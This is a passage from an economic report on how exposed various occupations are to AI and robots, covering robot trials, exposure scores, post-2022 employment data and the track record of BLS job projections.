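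Some robotaxi rides are also new demand. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) found that Waymo users cut their Uber trips at nearly the same rate as people who never used Waymo, while the Waymo users' total rides grew. The sample had only 268 Waymo users, all unusually heavy early adopters, so it is weak evidence about a city where robotaxis are everywhere. Such a city may exist soon, since Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly plans 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). Cost could slow this growth, because nearly half the miles Waymo's cars drive in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

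Driverless freight trucks are years behind. Aurora, the leading American company in driverless highway trucking, had 25 trucks operating in July 2026 and expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year. It had $2 million in revenue in the second quarter and lost $270 million, according to TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). By June its trucks had covered 440,000 driverless miles, about what four or five long-haul drivers cover in a year.

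A loaded truck at full speed needs a long distance to stop, so errors on highways have worse consequences than errors on city streets, even though highways look easier to drive. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) lists several companies that gave up on the technology or went out of business. It also notes that the law requires someone to put warning devices on the road after a breakdown, and a driverless truck has nobody on board to do it. Within weeks of the first driverless runs in 2025, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put observers back in its cabs, which eliminates the labor savings, and in July 2026 Paccar still had no plans to take drivers out.

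### Robots on building sites

Construction robots do best at tasks that repeat hundreds of times in the open. On a large solar farm, installers lift thousands of identical panels onto identical racks. The power company AES built a robot, Maximo, that lifts and places the panels while people do the remaining fastening and wiring. AES said in 2024 that Maximo could halve installation time. It had installed nearly 10 megawatts of panels by then, according to the company, which planned to reach 100 megawatts by 2025. Even 100 megawatts is about 0.3% of the large-scale solar capacity that Americans installed in 2024.

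TyBot, a robot made by Advanced Construction Robotics, ties rebar, the steel bars that reinforce concrete, on bridge decks. Workers who do this by hand spend hours bent over, wiring the bars together where they cross. TyBot rolls along a frame across the deck, uses a camera to find the crossings and ties them. The company advertises more than 1,000 ties an hour. Ironworkers still place the bars and tie the crossings the machine misses.

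The effect on crew size depends on how much of the job is tying. Suppose a crew of eight spends half its time on it. If the robot makes 90% of the ties and one person supervises it, the contractor needs about 5.4 workers to keep the same schedule, a third fewer. This reduction applies only on flat decks large enough to justify setting up the frame. The same manufacturer has built a second machine to lift and place the bars, which would take over some of the crew's remaining work.

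Drywall finishing means filling the joints between wall panels and sanding them smooth. Canvas's robot scans a wall, then sprays on compound and sands it with an arm on a mobile lift. Workers hang the panels and finish corners and awkward spots. Canvas trained union members to run the machine, which kept some of the new work within the trade. The published figures for all three robots mostly measure speed, which doesn't show whether contractors hired fewer people or took on more projects.

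These examples all involve new construction and don't show that a robot can find a broken wire inside the wall of an occupied house. They therefore support the earlier distinction between installation and repair.

### General-purpose robots in homes and factories

Replacing a tradesperson would take a robot that can do many different tasks in places it has never been. Several companies now train robot control models for this. These models turn camera images and an instruction in plain words into movements of the robot's arms. Developers train them on recordings from many kinds of robot, hoping that skills will carry over from one kind to another.

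Robots can use some of the skills they learn in training in homes they haven't seen before. The company Physical Intelligence tested its 2025 model π0.5 on household tasks in homes that weren't in the training data. With familiar kinds of objects, it succeeded 83% of the time. It went for the object it had been told to pick up in 86% of tries, while a version trained without data from robots in other homes did so in only 66%.

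Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a successor that can follow instructions for tasks it never saw in training and use unfamiliar kitchen appliances. The Decoder reports that a two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts with 80% success even though nobody had collected folding data for that machine. According to BusinessGhana, the success rate for using an air fryer rose from 5% to 95% after researchers spent half an hour rewording the instructions. This is encouraging for robotics because rewording takes much less effort than retraining, but the 95% depended on an expert who knew how to phrase the instructions.

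University-style experiments give similar numbers. In *DAM-VLA* (2026), a robot moving objects from place to place succeeded 91% of the time in familiar settings and 82% with new objects and backgrounds. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports a 92.5% success rate on short tasks with one arm. These tests are small, though. *Beyond Data Scaling* ran each task ten times, and a robot that succeeds all ten times could still have a true failure rate of about 26%.

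Remote workers handle some of the tasks that robots can't yet do alone. One company that uses Physical Intelligence's technology to fold laundry in homes and laundromats has remote specialists who step in when the robot gets stuck. When the robot maker 1X began taking orders in 2025 for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, it planned to have remote operators guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. When such a robot empties a dishwasher, a person in another city may be controlling it, possibly for lower pay.

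Factories are easier for robots because the parts arrive in the same place every time. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids at a BMW plant in South Carolina had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in over 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. This is useful work, but it is only one task, and factories have used ordinary robot arms for similar jobs for decades. UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, estimated in early 2026 that its humanoids were 30–50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes.

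### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has subsidized care robots for years because it has many old people and too few care workers. If robots were going to replace carers, Japanese nursing homes would be a likely place to see it first.

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) compared nursing homes with and without robots. It used regional differences in subsidies to isolate the robots' effect, since a well-run home might both buy robots and attract staff. Homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff. Regular nurses' monthly pay fell, possibly because they worked fewer night shifts or had a lighter load.

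The study's findings are good for job numbers and mixed for pay, but the "robots" it covers are bed sensors that alert staff when a resident gets up and machines that help with lifting, neither of which can wash or feed anyone. Japanese rules also require about one care worker for every three residents, so homes could not have cut many staff even if the machines had saved a lot of time. The study is therefore weak evidence about how a capable robot carer would affect jobs and pay.

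The anthropologist James Wright studied the use of robots in a care home for his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). Staff soon stopped using a lifting robot because fetching it and strapping residents in took longer than lifting them by hand. A humanoid robot that led exercise classes needed a carer beside it to get residents to join in. Those machines are now old, and better AI would make the exercise robot more engaging, but it would help less with the lifting robot because that robot's problem was mechanical.

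### A plumber's repair visit, task by task

Suppose a plumber goes to an old house to fix a leaking valve under the kitchen sink. The minutes below are assumptions for a 90-minute job.

| Task | Minutes | What AI can do | What robots have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the call and book a time | 5 | Do it alone | Not needed |
| Drive to the house | 20 | Plan the route | Robotaxis do it in some cities |
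| Find the leak and its cause | 15 | Guide, from photos and questions | Carried cameras through drains, with a person steering |
| Shut off the water, clear the cupboard | 5 | Guide | Moved household objects in unfamiliar homes, in trials |
| Undo a corroded fitting in a tight space | 15 | Neither: it can't feel when the pipe is about to give | Neither |
| Fit the new valve | 15 | Guide | Similar threaded parts, in simulation and on benches |
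| Test for leaks and wipe up | 10 | Guide | Wiped surfaces, in trials |
| Explain the repair, charge, guarantee it | 5 | Write the invoice | Not needed |

Various robots have done something similar to most of these tasks, but that falls far short of one robot doing them all in a single visit. If a robot succeeded at each of eight tasks 90% of the time, independently, it would complete the whole visit only 43% of the time. Failure on the corroded fitting would also be the most expensive, because a snapped pipe can flood the kitchen.

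AI could change the plumber's job even without a robot. If it saved 8 minutes by handling the call and the invoice and 5 minutes on the diagnosis, the plumber would spend 77 minutes on each job instead of 90 and could do 17% more of them. Demand would grow by less than that, because leaks don't become more common when repairs get cheaper. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.3, the formula from the first section gives about 10% fewer plumbers.

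AI guidance also lets less experienced people do some of the work. A householder using a phone camera and an AI model may be able to replace a simple valve, and a second-year plumber with the same help may be able to do work that used to require five years' experience. Plumbers' pay could therefore fall long before robots can do the physical work. Electricians' work is similar, but a beginner's wiring mistake can kill, so AI guidance opens less of it to amateurs.

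### How soon robots could reach this work

The best argument that robots will soon be able to do this work is how fast the abilities they lack are improving. On the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered every version correctly on every attempt in 30.5% of cases, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so in 62.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra 90.2%. Robot control models build on models like these, so much of the improvement carries over. By March 2026, Physical Intelligence's robots had progressed from short chores to tasks longer than ten minutes. Capable AI can also write robot software and run simulated training, which would speed up the research. Once one robot has learned to undo a corroded fitting, every robot of that type can have the skill by the next morning, whereas each human apprentice has to learn it individually.

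The best argument that automation will be delayed is that a robot also has to be cheap and dependable. The cost of an hour of human-equivalent work is the sum of the robot's hourly cost and its share of a remote helper's wage, divided by the robot's speed relative to a person's. The figures in the table are based on a robot that works 2,000 hours a year for four years, annual upkeep of 10% of its price, and a remote helper who earns $25 an hour.

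| Robot price | Time under remote control | Speed compared with a person | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 25% | 50% | $47.50 |
| $30,000 | 100% | 50% | $60.50 |
| $30,000 | 25% | 50% | $23.00 |
| $30,000 | 5% | 80% | $8.10 |

Reliability matters more here than purchase price, because a cheap robot that needs constant help costs more overall than an expensive one that needs a little. Accidents also add to the cost. If one visit in 200 caused $10,000 of water damage, the average cost per visit would rise by $50.

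The figures in the table also imply a different ranking of safe jobs from the usual one. American plumbers earn about $30 an hour and home care aides about $17. At $23 an hour, a robot that could do either job would cost less than the plumber but more than the aide. Low pay protects care work from automation, as it does fruit picking, and the best-paid trades offer the largest reward for automating them.

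Driving is a useful guide to timing because it went through the same stages. Optimists in the mid-2010s expected driverless trucks within a few years and were wrong by about a decade, but robotaxis spread quickly once they worked. Repair robots would also have some advantages over driverless trucks, such as being able to stop mid-job and ask for help, which a truck can't do at highway speed. Better AI makes another ten-year delay less likely than it was in 2015. Robots will probably do a growing share of new construction before they can handle repairs in old houses or wash a frightened patient, and they could plausibly remain unable to do those last two jobs into the 2030s. An apprentice who starts at 18 this year will still be working around 2070, so robots' present clumsiness doesn't guarantee that the work will last a whole career.

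## What exposure scores and recent employment data show

Robot tests cover one task at a time, so it is hard to rank occupations by them. Exposure scores can rank occupations, and newspapers often present the lowest-scoring ones as safe jobs. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviews 19 major studies that measure AI's effect on work. Most of these studies rely heavily on O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks, skills and abilities that each occupation requires.

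### How to score an occupation

One widely used method, published by Eloundou and colleagues in 2023, rates tasks by how much a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could speed them up. A task scores 1 if an LLM alone could double the worker's speed, 0.5 if the LLM would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores.

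The simplified task list below is for phlebotomists, who draw blood for tests. The time shares are assumptions, and only the score for explaining the procedure comes from the published ratings.

| Task | Share of time | Score | Adds to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw blood | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Label samples and check them against the order | 15% | 0.5 | 7.5 points |
| Explain the procedure to the patient | 10% | 1 | 10 points |
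| Enter patient and billing details | 10% | 0.5 | 5 points |
| Clean up and carry samples to the lab | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| **Exposure** | | | **22.5%** |

Nearly half of the phlebotomist's score depends on whether explaining a blood test to a patient counts as exposed. An LLM can explain the test very well, but the patient needs the explanation while sitting in the chair. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) rescored this task from 1 to 0, which would cut the phlebotomist's exposure to 12.5%. It also moved 534 other tasks from directly exposed to unexposed, along with 3,149 that had counted as exposed only with extra software. One of those was presenting cases to judges and juries, a task lawyers do.

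Observed exposure replaces some of this guesswork with records of what people use AI for. The AI company Anthropic counts a task only if an LLM could in theory speed it up and its model Claude already does enough of it at work. The task gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if Claude helps a person do it. If automatic entry of billing details were the only phlebotomist task in the records, phlebotomists' observed exposure would be 10%.

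Theoretical and observed scores can differ widely. In computer and mathematical occupations, LLMs could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude's recorded use covered only 33%. Some of the gap comes from laws, missing software and the need for a person to check the result. An LLM could speed up authorizing drug refills, for example, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it.

### The BLS categories

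In August 2026 BLS combined five existing scores into one rating for each occupation. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, three of the five are theoretical. Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents how ten uses of AI related to the abilities that jobs require. Eloundou and colleagues had human experts and GPT-4 rate tasks, and Eisfeldt and colleagues had an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, apply a similar scale. The other two scores are observed, and draw on use of Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

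The five scores use different scales, so BLS converted each into a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score. It then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two observed ranks. If an occupation ranked 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60 on the theoretical scores and 0.10 and 0.30 on the observed ones, its theoretical median would be 0.35 and its observed median would be 0.20.

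A clustering algorithm then grouped occupations with similar pairs of medians into four categories: low, moderate, high and very high. BLS rated 831 occupations this way, after estimating 211 missing ranks from the other data. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, about a quarter, were in the "very high" group.

That group includes both customer service representatives, whose employment BLS expects to shrink by 5% by 2035, and web developers, whose employment it expects to grow by nearly 4%. The categories don't distinguish between AI that replaces a worker and AI that makes the worker more productive.

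### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

About 30% of American workers are in occupations that score zero on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure. These workers include cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders, dishwashers and dressing room attendants. Manual workers such as roofers, loggers and dredge operators also score near the bottom on Microsoft's measure.

These scores mostly identify work that people don't use chatbots for. A dishwasher scores zero because few people ask Claude for help washing dishes, and the score would still be zero if a cheap dishwashing robot went on sale tomorrow. Most of the five sources that BLS used cover only language models, not image or video generation.

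The theoretical scores are also dated, because they rate AI as it stood in mid-2023 or earlier. AI's success rate on one set of software engineering problems rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024.

Another weakness of percentile ranks is that some occupation always ranks lowest, however much of its work AI can do. If AI became able to do twice as much of every job, no occupation's rank would change. BLS warns that a "low" rating doesn't mean an occupation is safe from future technology or that AI won't affect it.

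Low exposure to AI doesn't protect workers from other shocks. When the pandemic began in 2020, unemployment rose much more among the least AI-exposed workers, whose jobs were more likely to require working in person.

### Scores that include robots

Adding robots to the exposure scores almost reverses the ranking of occupations. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) listed 16 things robots are meant to do, such as gripping objects and moving over rough ground. They had an AI model rate how closely each one relates to 52 human abilities, then weighted the results by how much each occupation uses those abilities.

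Across 22 families of occupations, the robot ranking was nearly the reverse of the AI ranking (a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect reversal). In the table, a score of 0 is the average occupation and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Job family | Exposure to robots | Exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 1.07 | −0.96 |
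| Transportation and moving goods | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Installation and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Doctors, nurses and other health practitioners | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Healthcare support | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Personal care and service | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| Education and library | −1.45 | 1.02 |
| Legal | −1.43 | 1.39 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | 1.45 |

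Of 774 occupations, dredge operators and logging equipment operators, two of the supposedly safe jobs, are among the dozen most exposed to robots. Only healthcare support and personal care have average or lower exposure on both measures. That is some evidence for the popular guess that care work is insulated from automation, though both are so close to average on robots that a small change in method could push them above it.

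The robot scores are an upper limit, because they show which jobs robots would affect if the technology did everything its developers promise. They don't account for cost or for what today's machines can do. Hand sewers rank third, for example, though robots still have trouble handling floppy materials such as cloth.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) rates tasks by what robots have already shown they can do. Robots can do about three quarters of physical tasks by this standard, but mostly in limited settings such as a factory line built around them. These tasks take up 34% of American working hours. Robots and LLMs together can do or speed up about 80% of all work by time. Most of the rest is highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots still lack.

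Both studies rate driving as highly exposed to robots, but they differ on repair work. Sartor and colleagues put installation and repair close to the top, while Anthropic finds that robots can do little of a general repairer's job even under tightly controlled conditions. The results differ because the studies measure different things. Repair uses the abilities that developers are trying to give robots, but robots don't yet have enough of them. How long repairers stay insulated from automation therefore depends on how fast robots improve, which neither score measures.

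Cost is the main barrier to automation with robots today. According to Anthropic, robots can compete with human labor on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on Anthropic's index, gives welding as an example. Robots can weld, but automating the whole job, including moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as a human welder.

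Anthropic estimates that robots would take 40 years to become competitive for 10% of tasks if their prices keep falling at the past rate, about 3% a year. That rate would cut prices by roughly 70% over 40 years. If prices fell by 10% a year instead, they would drop that far in under 12 years, so the 40-year estimate depends on prices continuing to fall at the past rate.

*The OECD AI exposure measure* takes a third approach, comparing AI's current abilities in nine cognitive, social and physical areas with what each job requires. AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work. It is furthest from meeting those of jobs that involve judgment in context, understanding of other people and responsibility for complex decisions. The measure rates judges and therapists as less exposed than the LLM scores do, but it too is based on current abilities.

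### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In the best-known automation forecast, published in 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation within a decade or two. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) criticized their method in detail.

Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning experts to judge whether computer-controlled equipment, given enough data, could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations. They labeled 37 of them fully automatable. They then chose nine O\*NET measures of things they thought would be hard for machines, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They fitted a statistical model relating these measures to the 70 labels and used it to estimate a probability of automation for 702 occupations. They counted every job in an occupation with a probability of at least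 0.7 as high risk.

The labels were the weakest part. The experts judged accountants fully automatable after a quick look at a job description, although accountants interview staff and interpret a company's results. Coelli and Borland objected that people usually regarded interpretation as beyond AI. That objection is much weaker now, but a quick impression is still a poor basis for a forecast.

The results also contradicted Frey and Osborne's theory that dexterity and cramped workspaces make jobs harder to automate. Their model gave higher probabilities of automation to jobs that involve more of both. The scores are therefore of little use for judging whether dexterity protects plumbers.

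The 47% figure also depends heavily on the cutoff. In Coelli and Borland's recalculation, a cutoff of 0.5 puts 64% of jobs at high risk, while a cutoff of 0.9 puts only 31% at high risk. Counting every job in an automatable occupation as lost also raises the figure.

Coelli and Borland then checked the scores against employment from 2013 to 2018. High-risk occupations grew by about 7%, compared with 11% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The full set of probabilities predicted growth somewhat better, but it added no predictive power once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether jobs were routine and whether they were manual or mental. The number of personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne had rated high risk, nearly doubled from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

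In a 2022 study for BLS, Handel examined employment in 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples of jobs at risk. Between 2008 and 2018, employment in these occupations grew by 7.5% as a group, slightly faster than the 6.6% for all jobs. The number of interpreters rose by 49%, fast food and counter workers by 30% and heavy truck drivers by 9%.

Employment did fall in some of the examples, by 51% for telemarketers and 41% for computer programmers, but older technology such as the internet had already affected both. Handel also found that only 15% of occupations, with 9% of jobs, shrank by 25% or more per decade between 1999 and 2018. If Frey and Osborne's forecast is read as a count of jobs lost over 20 years, the whole workforce would have to shrink by about 25% per decade.

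These two checks are good evidence against the forecasts of the 2010s but much weaker evidence about current AI, because they used data from before ChatGPT. A truck driver's job looked safe in 2018 partly because driverless trucks didn't work yet.

### What has happened to exposed jobs since 2022

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure, mainly using Eloundou and colleagues' scores, and compares employment across the groups since ChatGPT's release.

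They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 19%, because every 100 young workers at the start became 89 in the more exposed groups and 110 in the others, and 89 is 19% below 110. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

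The gap grew mostly because employers hired fewer young people. Layoffs and resignations don't explain it, since young workers in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave, much like those in the least exposed jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work.

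Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen don't claim that AI caused all this. Their short companion piece, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), lists the reasons for doubt. Exposed and unexposed occupations also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

Education is the most serious complication. Among young workers at firms with records back to 2018, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's share of college graduates halves that difference to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which could be due to chance.

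This could mean that young graduates are having trouble for reasons unrelated to AI. But colleges mostly teach knowledge that people have written down, which LLMs are good at, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. The link to automated use and the continued widening after interest rates peaked both suggest that AI accounts for some of the gap, though how much is still unclear.

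Other studies have found mixed results. Using a national survey, Anthropic found no clear difference in unemployment between the most exposed workers and those with zero exposure. Its analysis could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. But it also found that the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites other research that found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK.

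The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that young workers in fields such as software and customer service were doing better than their peers in less exposed fields such as roofing and fitness training, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, found that employment and wages grew between 2019 and 2024 in the jobs where AI appears most useful, according to Microsoft's data. More than half of that period came before ChatGPT's release, so the findings are better evidence of how healthy these occupations were beforehand than of how AI has affected them.

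Official data have since shown a slight fall in employment for one exposed group. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) covers 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI, which together have about 10 million jobs. Their employment fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while overall employment rose by 0.8%. The group lost about 20,000 jobs, leaving it with about 100,000 fewer than if it had grown at the average rate. Customer service representatives lost the most. The group also includes medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing fast, so combined employment in the other occupations fell by more than 0.2%.

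### Whether low-exposure jobs gained

The same figures show that other occupations gained little. Assuming the country had about 155 million jobs, employment outside the 18 exposed occupations grew by about 0.9%, barely more than the average of 0.8%.

In ADP's data, young workers' employment in less exposed occupations grew by about 10% in three and a half years. That figure is probably too high for the country as a whole, because the sample includes only firms that stayed in business throughout, and such firms tend to grow faster than average. Young workers' employment rose in about 60% of the least exposed occupations but not in the rest, even though AI could do little of the work in them.

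These gains also only partly offset the losses in more exposed occupations, which had about 57% of the jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds in November 2022. Employment in those occupations fell 11%, which removed about 6% of the age group's jobs, and growth in less exposed occupations added back only about 4%. Total employment for the age group fell 2%.

There is even less evidence that low exposure raises pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers were adjusting through hiring rather than base pay, so pay in less exposed jobs has not risen relative to pay in more exposed ones. Just before ChatGPT's release, workers in the most exposed quarter already earned 47% more on average than those with zero exposure.

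Anthropic finds that over the past 50 years, employment and wages have fallen more in jobs where robots can do more of the work. Robots may not have caused all of this, since foreign competition hit many of the same factory jobs. But the pattern is a reason to doubt that physical work has been safe from automation.

### Crowding

Displaced office workers could also crowd into low-exposure occupations and lower pay there. Even a small shift could matter, because the job families heavily exposed to AI are much larger than the trades. By Sartor and colleagues' figures, about 49 million people work in office support, sales, management, and business and finance, compared with about 12.4 million in construction and repair. If 1% of the larger group moved into construction and repair, that workforce would grow by about 4%.

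Suppose 5% of displaced office workers become electricians, joining the roughly 800,000 there are now. The effect on pay depends on h, the percentage by which employers would increase hiring of electricians for each 1% fall in their pay. If the number of electricians grows by a fraction s and everyone finds work, pay is multiplied by (1 + s)^(−1/h).

| Office jobs lost | New electricians | Increase in supply | Fall in pay if h = 0.5 | Fall in pay if h = 1 | Fall in pay if h = 2 |
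|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 752,100 (the BLS projection for 2025–35) | 38,000 | 5% | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| 1.74 million (10% of office support) | 87,000 | 11% | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| 4.35 million (25% of office support) | 217,500 | 27% | 38% | 21% | 11% |

The first row probably overstates the effect of the BLS projection, because many of those jobs will disappear as people retire. All three rows also hold the demand for electrical work constant. A construction boom that raised demand by 11% would cancel the pay cut in the second row, but laid-off office workers might spend less on their homes, which would deepen the cut.

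Training requirements do the most to protect electricians from an influx of displaced workers. Employers and unions offer a limited number of apprenticeships, which usually take four or five years, longer than many displaced workers will be able to wait. According to the Inquirer, researchers at GovAI and Brookings estimate that 6.1 million American workers are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. Most do clerical and administrative work, and about 86% are women. Few women work as electricians, so these workers seem more likely to move into home care, cleaning, shops or restaurants, where a newcomer can start within weeks.

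Crowding could therefore lower pay first in some of the occupations with the lowest exposure scores. Care aides are less exposed than average to AI and about average for robots, but their training is short, so new workers could easily enter the occupation and push down pay.

Young people could lower electricians' pay more by entering the trade than middle-aged office workers could, because they can afford the training. Suppose 20,000 electricians retire each year and 20,000 apprentices replace them. If fear of AI doubled the intake and training took five years, the number of qualified electricians wouldn't rise for the first five years. By the tenth year there would be 100,000 more, an increase of 12.5%. With h at 1 and steady demand, pay would then be about 11% lower.

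People now retraining for the trades would take years to affect qualified workers' pay, so the lack of a general pay shift in ADP's data by June 2026 offers little reassurance to someone starting an apprenticeship now. Apprenticeship places are a better early indicator than wages. If employers and unions keep the number of places fixed, existing electricians' pay is fairly safe from an influx of new workers, but the trade can't take in many of the people counting on it.

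## How past government job projections turned out

BLS publishes official job forecasts for electricians and other occupations in its *Occupational Outlook Handbook*. The handbook was first published in the 1940s for returning soldiers and is now the most visited part of the bureau's website, according to The Indicator from Planet Money's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026). BLS has based the handbook on numerical projections since 1960.

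These projections cover only the number of jobs. But unlike exposure scores, they account for demand, and there are enough old ones to check how they turned out.

### How BLS makes a projection

*How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020) describes how BLS starts with the whole economy and works down to single occupations. BLS first projects the population, the share of people in the labor force and total output (GDP). It assumes full employment in the final year, so it never projects that a decade will end in a recession. It then estimates how much consumers, foreign buyers and others will buy from each industry.

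Many industries sell mostly to other industries, so BLS uses an input-output model, which traces each purchase back through the suppliers. In an example from Rosenthal (1999), *The quality of BLS projections*, car purchases create demand for steel, which creates demand for iron ore. Once BLS has projected an industry's output, it divides that by the projected output per worker to get the industry's employment.

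In the last step, BLS splits each industry's workers into occupations, using a table called the National Employment Matrix. In 2019, for example, flight attendants made up 25.8% of workers in scheduled air transportation, and pilots and flight engineers 16.1%. These shares come mainly from a survey of employers, according to BLS's *Employment Projections* (2018). BLS analysts then raise or lower an occupation's share if they expect a lasting change in how the industry uses it.

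Suppose an economy has a million construction workers, 8% of them electricians, and a million factory workers, 2% of them electricians. If construction output grows by 20% and output per worker by 5%, construction employment rises by about 14% (1.20 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.14). If factory output grows by 10% and output per worker by 25%, factory employment falls by 12% (1.10 ÷ 1.25 = 0.88).

| | Construction | Factories | Total |
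|---|---|---|---|
| All workers now | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| All workers in ten years | 1,143,000 | 880,000 | 2,023,000 |
| Electricians now | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Electricians in ten years, same shares | 91,400 | 17,600 | 109,000 |
| Electricians in ten years, construction share down to 7% | 80,000 | 17,600 | 97,600 |

If electricians' share of construction jobs stays at 8%, the projected number of electricians grows by 9%. But if an analyst expects prefabricated wiring to reduce that share to 7%, the projected number falls by 2.4%. A single judgment about technology can determine whether BLS projects growth or decline.

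Technology affects the calculation through both output per worker and the occupation shares. BLS assumes that technology will keep changing at about its past pace, as noted in *Estimating Occupational Employment*, an August 2026 study from the Cleveland Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks. If AI makes technology change much faster, both parts of the calculation could be wrong.

### The score for 2014–24

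BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 found that its projections correctly predicted whether an occupational group would grow or shrink 86% of the time. They were less accurate about the amount of growth. BLS projected an average of 6.5%, but the actual figure was 12.9%. Overall, the projections did only slightly better than a forecast that the mix of jobs would not change at all.

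The direction score is high partly because most occupations grow when the economy does. Of BLS's 22 broad occupational groups, 18 grew over the decade, so someone who predicted growth for every group would have been right 82% of the time.

The error in average growth mostly reflects the economy as a whole. BLS attributes it to the expansions that followed the Great Recession and the pandemic. The error matters little to someone choosing between two careers, because if every occupation grows six points faster than projected, their ranking by growth stays the same.

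The most important comparison for that choice is with the naive model, which assumes that each occupation keeps its present share of employment. In the example above, the naive model would keep electricians at 5% of all workers and project about 101,000 electricians. BLS scores a set of projections by adding up the absolute differences between each occupation's projected and actual shares. The total for detailed occupations was 19.6 percentage points for BLS and 21.1 for the naive model.

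These totals count every misplaced worker twice, once in the occupation with too many people and once in the occupation with too few. After halving, BLS put 9.8% of workers in the wrong occupation, compared with about 10.6% for the naive model. The naive model assumes no change, so its error also measures how much the mix of jobs changed. On balance, BLS anticipated only about 7% of that change.

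BLS projections were much more accurate for some groups than for others. The table shows how much each group's share of employment rose or fell, and how far the projection was from the actual share.

| Group | Actual change in share (points) | BLS error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, nurses and other health practitioners | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Production (mostly factory work) | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Office and administrative support | 2.07 | 1.44 |
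| Sales | 1.69 | 1.55 |
| Management | 2.11 | 2.17 |
| Computer and mathematical | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Construction and extraction | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Transportation and moving goods | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Healthcare support | 0.02 | 0.46 |

BLS anticipated almost all of the change for health practitioners, about two thirds for factory workers, less than a third for office workers, and less than a tenth for sales workers. Software has taken over many tasks in office and sales jobs, so the projections did worst on some of the changes that most interest people worried about automation.

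### Earlier rounds

BLS has published similar scores for earlier decades. The last column of the table shows how much smaller BLS's error in detailed occupation shares was than the naive model's.

| Period | Direction right | Right on which would outgrow the economy | Projected growth | Actual growth | BLS error | Naive error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
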